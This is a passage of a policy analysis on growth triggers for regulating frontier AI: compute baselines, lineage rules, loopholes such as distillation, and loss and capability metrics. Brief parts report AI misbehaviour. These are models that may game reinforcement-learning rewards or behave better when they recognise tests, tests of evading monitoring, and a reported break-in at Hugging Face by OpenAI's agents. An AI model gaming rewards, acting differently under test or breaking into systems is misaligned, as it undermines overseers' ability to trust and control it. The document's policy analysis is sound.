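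Officials could publish the amount of growth without the underlying totals, but even this can reveal too much. If a developer had already disclosed a run of 4×10^25 FLOP, an announcement that its next run was 3.2 times larger would reveal the new total of about 1.3×10^26. Officials could reveal less by publishing a broad band, such as "between three and ten times", which would still show the public that there had been a large increase.

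*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments confidentially collect figures on how companies divide their computing, and perhaps publish only industry totals. The totals would help in following the general trend and deciding how high to set a growth trigger. They could not replace a record for each developer, because one company's tenfold increase might barely change the total.

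## How could an AI developer reset its baseline?

A record of past training runs is useful only if officials can tell which run to compare a new model with. This is usually easy for a weapon, because Congress funds a named programme and officials approve a cost estimate for it before full development. To start again under another name, the Defense Department would have to ask Congress to fund the new programme. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that a company can copy, retrain, enlarge or use to teach another model, and the company alone decides what to call the result.

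Names are a poor guide to a model's history. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss. This is consistent with both models being built on one main training run, but does not prove it. A regulator that relied on names would treat o1 as a new model with no history.

No law has a growth trigger for AI, so no developer has had a legal baseline to reset. Most of the routes below are hypothetical, although some involve things companies already do for other reasons.

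| Route | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a new model | attach the baseline to the company and to the model's lineage | building new models from old ones is routine; no known case of doing it to avoid a report |
| Make many small modifications | count cumulative compute | repeated fine-tuning is routine; no known evasion |
| Inflate the first estimate | use the compute of completed runs | only a possibility |
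| Move work to an affiliate | count affiliates together | only a possibility |
| Revise the company's own policy | keep a dated public record of changes | several companies have done it, for reasons outsiders cannot fully check |

### Declaring a new model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a European developer cannot start a fresh record by fine-tuning its own model and renaming it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a developer's further training of its own model never creates a new one. The developer can still begin another pre-training run, which creates a new model even if much of the training data comes from the old one.

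Attaching the baseline to the company, as suggested earlier, covers that case, but it does not help if a different firm takes over the model, because the new owner has no earlier runs. A rule therefore also needs a baseline that follows the model's lineage, meaning the chain of earlier models from which the developer trained, fine-tuned or distilled it. The company baseline is still necessary because a much larger model trained from scratch has no earlier models in its lineage.

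Casper and colleagues reach a similar view, but their concern is redundant regulation. Two models may differ by only a little fine-tuning, so imposing the same duties on each can be wasteful. They suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families", and leave the details to others.

### Adding compute in small amounts

If a law counted only the latest round of training, a developer could stay under the reporting threshold by building a very large model in several smaller rounds. California and New York prevent this by using the same cumulative count as Illinois, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

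Counting compute cumulatively is enough to enforce a fixed limit but not a growth trigger. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP and then adds 2×10^25 FLOP four times, bringing the total to 6, 8, 10 and then 12×10^25 FLOP. The total triples, but growth over the previous version falls from 50 per cent to 33, 25 and then 20 per cent. Officials would see the tripling only if they also kept the original figure.

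### Inflating the first figure

A developer can inflate a forecast for free, so the baseline should be the compute used in a completed training run. The developer could still inflate that figure by running its chips for longer than necessary, but at Heim and Koessler's rental price an extra 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, which few companies would pay to avoid filing a report.

Forecasts remain useful as a check. Officials could compare the estimate in a developer's notice to the Commission with the finished run, and question a developer whose estimates were always far too high.

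The Commission's 30 per cent margin of error is harder to deal with. If a developer overstated its first run by 30 per cent and understated its second by 30 per cent, a real threefold increase would appear as only 1.6-fold. Requiring the same method for both runs would prevent most of this distortion.

### Moving work to an affiliate

When California measures a developer's revenue, it includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. The law has no such rule for compute. This matters little for a fixed limit, because a subsidiary that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer itself. Under a growth trigger, however, the same subsidiary would have no earlier runs to compare against and so nothing to report. Applying California's definition of an affiliate to training records as well as revenue would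 prevent this.

Independent companies that work together need a further rule. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. Otherwise one partner could partly train a model and release it openly, and the other could download it and finish training it, with neither reaching a threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when a consortium builds a model, the legally responsible provider in the EU is typically the coordinator. If officials kept training records only for providers, the partners could start a new record by choosing a different coordinator for each model. It would be safer to enter each model in every partner's record and let one partner file the report.

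The situation is different when two companies have no agreement between them. When one firm modifies another's published model, the Commission judges case by case whether the result is a new model, using its one-third guideline as a presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The modifying firm usually isn't evading anything, but its model should still count as part of the original model's lineage.

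### Rewriting the company's own policy

Companies have already changed growth triggers they set for themselves. Anthropic (2026) records that it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after finishing one round of tests three days late. A company can also stop measuring something. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would address that risk in other ways.

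A dated public record lets outsiders see such changes, though it does not prevent them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, with a log of the differences. In May 2026 its website offered marked-up comparisons for four of the seven revisions it then listed. It offered none for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, though the company published its reasons for the changes separately.

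Anyone can use that record to see that Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced it with a commitment to publish an extra risk analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy gives no number, and Anthropic decides what is significant.

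Anthropic can also reset the new baseline easily, because an analysis in a system card, the document it publishes with each new model, is enough. A series of small improvements might therefore never require an extra analysis. The harm is limited because each system card includes an analysis and Anthropic still publishes regular risk reports.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it will not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points are reasonable, and a public record helps with both because it shows what a company gave up and what it offered instead.

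SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks, but a company can keep its more ambitious promises in other documents. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and keeps its older Preparedness Framework separate. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53. A growth trigger found only in a voluntary document would presumably have no force under the California law. A drafter could require any numerical trigger to appear in the compliance document. The drafter could also require a developer that changes its trigger to apply both the old and new versions to its next model, so that the change could not excuse a model already due for testing.

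### Four ways to gain ability with less counted compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable while using less of the training compute that laws count. It covers fixed thresholds, mainly those in the AI Act and the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. Its examples show that the techniques work, but none shows a developer using one to escape a rule.

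For a growth trigger, it matters whether a technique resets the baseline or only creates a gap in measurement. With a measurement gap, the baseline stays the same, but the compute figure understates how much the model has improved.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy | Effect on a growth trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | depends on whether the law counts it | count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | reset, if the result counts as a new model |
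| Model reuse | up to about tenfold | cover the new model if its teacher is over the limit, or divide the limit by ten | reset, and a gap |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | lower the limit to between 2 and 5×10^25 FLOP in the US | reset, if the result counts as a new model; otherwise a gap |
| More compute at inference | about a hundredfold | add the equivalent amount of training compute | gap only |

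**Fine-tuning.** The paper compares three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with the models they came from. Fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute in every case, but could still raise test scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos would nevertheless ignore small amounts of fine-tuning because it is so common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

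They derive their 15 per cent line from a scaling law. A model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, varies by about 1 per cent for random reasons, so they take a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. In the scaling law, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so the extra compute needed is

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 per cent

which they round up to 15. This shows when an improvement becomes detectable, which is not the same as when it becomes dangerous. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

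Officials would add separate rounds of fine-tuning together. As with any series of small steps, this only works if they compare the total with the original run.

The vetoed California bill SB 1047 had a different weakness. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes its special category for fine-tuning that used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. But as Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 9×10^25 without being covered by the bill.

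**Model reuse.** In knowledge distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher". Kickstarting also uses teachers, but lets the student surpass them. Reincarnation reuses earlier work in reinforcement learning so that a new model need not start from nothing. The savings vary widely:

- MiniMA, distilled from a version of Llama 2, took 50 times less compute.
- The best distilled models in another experiment matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.
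- A kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnation saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the aim was to match the earlier model, and 2 to 5 times when it was to surpass it.

The tenfold estimate is therefore rough. It combines figures for compute, training steps and model size, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

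Model reuse is the clearest way to reset the baseline, because the student model has its own short training record, which leaves out the teacher model's compute. A developer could train a teacher above the limit, never release it, and sell only the student. Its success would depend on whether officials looked for unreleased models. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 left out the teacher's compute in this way, though DeepSeek had no threshold to avoid.

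New York's original RAISE Act addressed baseline resets through distillation by covering any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped that clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, before the law takes effect in January 2027. California's text counts modifications to an earlier model, but training a separate student model on a teacher model's outputs is probably not a modification of the teacher.

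In **model expansion**, a developer can add untrained parameters to a finished model and then train the larger version, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. One method cut the compute needed to train the language models BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium by 44.7 and 22.5 per cent, starting from models half their size. Another cut the training compute for an image model by 76.4 per cent.

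Cumulative counting stops the developer from treating the two stages as separate models, but it doesn't account for the compute that the technique saves. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the fixed limit to allow for this saving, but that is difficult for a growth trigger. A saving of 20 per cent would mean multiplying the counted compute by 1.25, and a saving of 76 per cent would mean multiplying it by more than four. Because the range is so wide, it would be better for developers to state that they used the technique than for a law to prescribe a multiplier.

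**More compute at inference.** Inference is the computing a model does to answer a request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times the usual amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP on a request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, the paper's remedy would treat it as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The baseline does not change, because there is no new model or training run. The paper notes two difficulties. Each answer would cost far more, which may put developers off, and in mathematics and coding, officials would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models.

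### One lineage under three rules

A hypothetical developer makes five models, Heron 1 to Heron 4 and Swift 1. It trains Heron 1 from scratch and makes each later Heron by training the previous one further. Swift 1 is a separate model that learns from material Heron 4 generated.

All three rules count cumulative compute and use the multiples suggested earlier, so the developer must report when a model's compute reaches three times the current baseline or ten times the original one. The developer resets the current baseline after every model. Without a lineage rule, each product name has its own baselines. Under the lineage rule, a model made from an earlier one inherits the earlier model's baselines, and its compute includes that of all its ancestors, each counted once.

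| Model | New compute (10^25 FLOP) | Lineage total (10^25 FLOP) | Current baseline only | Current and original | Both, plus lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | sets baseline | sets baseline | sets baseline |
| Heron 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | report | report | report |
| Heron 3 | 3.5 | 7.0 | no report | no report | no report |
| Heron 4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | no report | report | report |
| Swift 1 | 24.0 | 34.5 | sets new baseline | sets new baseline | report |

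Heron 2 is 3.5 times the current baseline, so every rule requires a report. Heron 4 is only 1.5 times Heron 3 but 10.5 times Heron 1, so only a comparison with the original baseline triggers a report. Swift 1 used more new compute than the four Herons together, but only the lineage rule requires a report for it. Its lineage total is 3.3 times the current baseline and 34.5 times the original, so it meets both tests.

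A company-wide baseline would also have caught Swift 1, whose own 24×10^25 FLOP is only 2.3 times the total for Heron 4 but 24 times the total for Heron 1. If the developer had trained Swift 1 without using any Heron model, the company-wide baseline would have caught it but the lineage rule would not have. Only the lineage rule would have caught Swift 1 if the developer had sold Heron 4 to an unrelated firm that then made Swift 1.

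A fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would have caught Heron 4 and Swift 1, because it doesn't depend on a baseline and giving a model a new name doesn't affect it. It would have missed Heron 2. This is a good reason to keep a fixed limit alongside any growth trigger, and to use the trigger for cases the limit misses.

The lineage rule depends on developers disclosing what they trained a model on. A company's engineers would know that Swift 1 learned from Heron 4, but an outsider might not be able to tell. An auditor would need access to the training data as well as the chip records.

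### Honest resets and false alarms

Developers sometimes have good reasons to start a new baseline. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 3.6×10^25 FLOP, then switches to a design that uses a tenth of the parameters for each token. On the same data, the new model takes 3.6×10^24 FLOP. If its successor takes 1.8×10^25 FLOP, compute has grown fivefold within the new design but is still half the old figure. Using the first model of the new design as the baseline makes the rule more sensitive here, because a comparison with the old model would show a fall.

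A change of design should therefore allow a new current baseline, provided that the developer gives its reasons and the original baseline stays on the record. If the new design instead needs four times the compute for the same ability, the developer will have to file a report on a change of little importance, which it could explain in one paragraph.

Abandoned runs are harder to handle. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10×10^25 FLOP, finds a fault in the data after 6×10^25, and starts again. When the second run finishes, the model has taken 10×10^25 FLOP and the whole project 16×10^25. If the next model takes 40×10^25 FLOP, that is four times the finished run but only 2.5 times the project total. With a threefold trigger, counting the abandoned work in the baseline would prevent a report.

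Casper and colleagues would count abandoned work. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches and repeated computation, because developers could then omit substantial parts of a project. That criticism is sound for a fixed limit, where a lower total helps the developer, but a developer benefits from a higher total in its baseline. The simplest solution is to report abandoned runs separately and leave them out of the baseline. If a later model uses an abandoned run's parameters or outputs, the run was not abandoned and belongs in the lineage.

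A developer may also need to change what it measures. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its policy that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that it might adopt another metric. It measured improvements from fine-tuning in months because it had no better way. Officials can treat a change of metric like any other change of method and recalculate the old baseline.

The burden of a false alarm depends on what the developer must do in response. According to Anthropic, testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods. The company had an interest in a longer interval, but its explanation is plausible because the same specialists would have had to do both. Filing a compute figure takes far less work than testing for dangerous abilities. Some false alarms are therefore acceptable if a growth trigger requires only a short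 report and officials then decide whether the model needs testing.

Without a filter, the lineage rule would create many false alarms. If the developer in the example distilled Heron 4 into a small model for phones, using 0.1×10^25 FLOP, the lineage total would be 10.6×10^25 FLOP. This is more than ten times the original baseline, so even this minor model would need a report. The 15 per cent line proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos would work better as a filter than as a test of danger. A new model would need a report only if the compute added since the last report exceeded 15 per cent of the lineage total at that time. Small additions would still accumulate towards the 15 per cent.

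### Small developers

Each remedy adds paperwork, and large companies can handle more of it. In its proposal for transparency rules, Anthropic argued that they should apply only to the largest developers, to avoid burdening start-ups whose models carry little risk of catastrophic harm. Lawmakers have been receptive to such concerns. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue level for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits. New York, unlike California, exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research.

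Pistillo and Villalobos reply that few organisations would be affected. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 with a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24. They concede that this could change because model reuse is cheap. For example, a team of six built Orca, a model trained on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A fixed minimum size resolves most of the objection, but under a lineage rule it has to apply to the developer's own compute as well as to the total. A university group that fine-tunes an open model would have to count all the compute used to train that model. If the original took 4×10^25 FLOP, the group's model would exceed a minimum of 10^25 FLOP even if the group had used only a few hours of chip time. A rule could require a report only if the lineage total exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the developer and its affiliates have added at least 10^24 FLOP of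 their own within a year. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which is beyond most student projects but trivial for a leading developer.

Revenue is a worse basis for the minimum because a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a very large model and still count as small. New York's original law avoided this by defining large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total.

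The minimum excludes small teams that distil a capable model for very little money. Lowering it enough to include them would also bring in thousands of harmless projects, and the compute figures would not help officials pick out the dangerous ones.

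## Does growth in compute or cost still show what regulators need to know?

Growth in training compute still shows which companies are building much larger models, and can do so before the models exist. But it is a less reliable guide than it used to be to how fast models are improving. Compute figures were always likely to miss distilled models, which take little compute to train. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that they may now also miss improvements in some of the strongest models. Training cost has the same weakness, because most of the money goes to the chips that supply the compute.

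### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as the first filter, and it has the advantage that developers know it before training. Large runs are also hard to hide. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, and the developer's chip supplier, its power company and many of its staff will know about the chips. Smaller runs are easier to hide, since 10^24 operations would take only about 290 chips over the same period.

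Capability has also risen with compute over long periods. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Training GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments by the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) on a study that California had commissioned, defends thresholds because they help keep a policy proportionate and narrow. LawAI also expects any numerical threshold to go out of date. In a separate commentary, it says that officials may learn that models above the threshold are harmless, or that better algorithms, distillation and heavier use of inference may make models below it worth covering. LawAI feared that California would leave out any way of updating its numbers unless someone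 championed one, but SB 53 did get a yearly review.

### The objections of 2024

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, noting that small new models were already beating much larger old ones. She also argued that scaling laws do not predict practical abilities, and that developers can greatly improve a model with little or no extra training compute.

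Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the models released each year, combined with other indicators of risk. A moving threshold would stay up to date, but it would hide industry-wide growth, just as regular increases in a legal limit would.

California's expert group reached a similar view of fixed limits in 2025. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, contrasts a small model that helps to design malicious software with a large one that a business uses only for analytics. A limit on size would cover the large model and miss the small one, which poses the greater risk.

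Much of what has happened since supports Hooker. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. At roughly the same time, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, arrived and developers began using reinforcement learning more heavily. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, something else must have caused the faster progress. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, though the timing does not prove that it was responsible.

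### What a growth trigger would have caught

Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models were below the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That threshold may never have covered many models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few exceeded it. Anthropic wants large developers' duties to start at 10^25 FLOP, which would bring many more of its own models under the rules.

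A growth trigger might not have done much better than the 10^26 FLOP limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $20 million to $40 million buys between 2.9×10^25 and 5.7×10^25 FLOP. A later model could have used between 1.8 and 3.5 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still stayed below 10^26. A trigger set at threefold growth would have caught only the upper end of that range.

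The table applies three rules to a hypothetical developer's newest model. The growth trigger has a minimum size of 10^25 FLOP.

| Change since the last model | Fixed limit, 10^26 | Fixed limit, 10^25 | Threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rises from 2×10^25 to 8×10^25 | no report | report | report |
| Compute rises from 8×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 | report | report | no report |
| Compute stays at 8×10^25, but better algorithms make each operation four times as useful | no report | report | no report |

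The growth trigger beats the 10^26 limit only in the first row, and the lower fixed limit catches that case too. Unlike the lower limit, the trigger singles out the report that shows a jump. Officials would not learn about the better algorithms in the third row from either the trigger or the lower limit.

That row may be close to what has been happening at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the company to study how much AI is speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. A report on training compute would not have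 shown this acceleration unless compute had also risen.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The calculation starts with the probability *p* that a model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table gives OpenAI's published losses as perplexities, on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

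| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Levels still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | unknown |

Pachocki argues that growth in compute or cost remains a useful measure as benchmarks are replaced, regardless of how much of the research AI does. He says developers should reach safety milestones before passing a limit, and gives as an example a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

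Loss figures capture one kind of progress that compute misses, because a better way to train on the same data with the same chips lowers loss without changing FLOP. According to a second post by thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus said in a personal capacity that they preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, which is comparable with OpenAI's figures because both companies divide text into tokens the same way.

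A limit on loss is weak because loss does not reliably indicate what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so whoever set a limit at 0.70 would not know which abilities it restricted. The link between loss and ability also seems to have been weak for years. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work after pre-training.

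The graph then falls steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. This complicates Hooker's case, because scale looked less important for a while, but further investment in pre-training, some of it in compute, then appears to have produced gains.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but argued that pre-training loss would be a poor basis for a speed limit. He cited the OpenAI models whose capability scores rose while their loss hardly changed, as well as his own company's models. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet differed very little in loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

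He also expects developers to respond badly to a limit on loss. They could game the figure, as people tend to do with any measure that becomes a target. They could also shift effort to reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. If that training rewards the wrong things, a model may learn to score well at the expense of what its developers want. Anthropic's recent safety results give some support to this worry. The company's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better, falls as the pre-trained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that kept pre-trained models small could lose that benefit. Kaplan cautions that the newer models are also better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they recognise that they are being tested.

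He prefers a combination of capability benchmarks after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is accelerating research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. He did not propose a number for any of them, at least in IT之家's account. OpenAI's suggestion is cruder but closer to something a regulator could enforce.

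The two companies' measures would detect different improvements.

| Source of improvement | Training compute | Pre-training loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger main run | yes | yes | yes |
| Better pre-training methods | no | yes | yes |
| More reinforcement learning | yes, if the rule counts it | no | yes |
| More computing for each answer | no | no | yes, if the tests allow it |

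Capability tests best show what regulators need to know, but their results come latest. A developer knows the planned compute before training and can measure loss during it, but can't test the finished model's abilities until training ends. The developer could still report the test results before releasing the model, or before letting it do research on its successor.

### Setting a baseline in other units

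The Nunn-McCurdy Act compares costs in percentages, which makes sense because cost has a meaningful zero. A model's loss has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 cuts the loss by 16 per cent and the perplexity by 14 per cent. It also closes 25 per cent of the gap between the starting loss and the minimum if the minimum is 0.3, or 48 per cent if it is 0.6. A drafter who wrote "a 20 per cent improvement" into a law would have to specify whether it referred to the loss, the perplexity or the remaining gap, and the gap can't be calculated without knowing the minimum.

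Capability indexes have a similar problem. Epoch AI's index, which Anthropic adapted, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form, it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so adding or subtracting 100 from every *C* and *D* would not change any prediction. On Anthropic's scale, o3's score of 149 is 17 per cent above GPT-4o's 127. Subtract 100 from both scores and it is 81 per cent above.

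A rule can avoid this by setting its thresholds in points on a capability index. Suppose it requires a report when a model is 8 points above the current baseline or 10 above the original, and Anthropic resets the current baseline after every model. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is 3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7 points above 3.6, so neither reaches the 8-point threshold. But 3.7 Sonnet is 10 points above 3.5 Sonnet, the original baseline, so it would need a report. Two baselines work for a capability index much as they do for the cost of a missile. OpenAI's o1 is 15.5 points above GPT-4o, so that single step would have required a report.

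The measurements may not be precise enough for such small steps. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on its public index, with an interval nearly 7 points wide (151.5 to 158.4). Anthropic's scores are on a different scale, so the comparison is rough, but an 8-point trigger would probably produce some reports by chance alone.

### A new test is a new baseline

Every benchmark eventually stops measuring progress. A model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent on MMLU, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. The score nearly doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would have set off any plausible growth trigger. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, leaving room for a relative increase of less than 8 per cent, so a 15 per cent trigger could never have gone off again, however good the models became. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A regulator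 that had relied on them would have needed a harder test, with no earlier scores for comparison.

A developer could also reset the baseline for loss, by changing the text it measures loss on. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that they had not trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It chose code because that is what it uses most today, and it concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another developer might have equally good reasons to choose scientific papers, and to switch to other text two years later.

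A change in how a model divides text into tokens can hide an improvement. Suppose a developer's old tokenizer splits a one-million-byte test file into 250,000 tokens, and the model's loss is 0.80 per token. The developer's new tokenizer uses longer tokens and splits the same file into 200,000.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss on the file | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old tokens | 250,000 | 0.80 | 200,000 | 0.289 |
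| New model, if it had kept the old tokens | 250,000 | 0.70 | 175,000 | 0.252 |
| New model, new tokens | 200,000 | 0.875 | 175,000 | 0.252 |

The new model predicts the file considerably better than the old one, even though its loss per token is higher (0.875 compared with 0.80). Microsoft has suggested that laboratories may need to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the size of the file and so does not depend on how the file is split into tokens. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a similar change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

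Bits per byte fixes the token problem but not a change of test file. If the test file changes, the old model has to be run on the new one, just as officials would recalculate an old compute baseline after a change of counting method. Compute can be recalculated from records alone, but retesting requires the old model itself, so a law would have to require developers to keep a working copy of any model that served as a baseline. Storage costs little compared with training, and the requirement would be easy to check.

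An independent party would also have to hold the test. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic could add or drop benchmarks for sound technical reasons and shift every model's score, including the baseline. OpenAI's held-out code is useful only while it stays out of training data, which becomes less likely as more companies test on it.

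### Measuring the company

A growing number of proposals concern how a company uses its computing as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 for three such measures. Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and had some part in more than 90 per cent. Anthropic's monitors examined over a billion decisions by research agents, more than 30,000 of which ran at once, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The third measure was how Anthropic divided its computing between capability and safety work.

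The 26 per cent figure would suit a fixed limit better than a growth trigger. A share can never exceed 100 per cent, so this one cannot quadruple. A rise from 90 per cent to 100 would count as growth of only 11 per cent, even though it would mean that people no longer led any of the work.

California may soon require companies to report some of these numbers. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended new AI safety laws, including independent testing throughout a model's development. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that each company would report every quarter how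 it divides its computing, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could limit that share.

The plan avoids the main weakness of a compute limit on models, because a company could not escape the report by training a smaller model. But it allows another form of re-baselining, in which companies relabel their AI research as something else. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research in a way that prevents this. If a company reclassified half of its AI research as product testing, its reported share would halve.

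A share can also mislead without any relabelling. Suppose a company's computing quadruples in a year while the share used for automated research falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The company would report that the share fell by a third, even though the computing used for that research grew 2.7-fold. California should therefore ask for amounts as well as percentages, and keep the first quarter's figures for comparison.

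Compute and cost figures will not reveal some dangers. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Officials would have learned more from a duty to report such incidents than from the exact compute of the models involved. OpenAI has since asked California to require closer monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

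### Which measure to rely on

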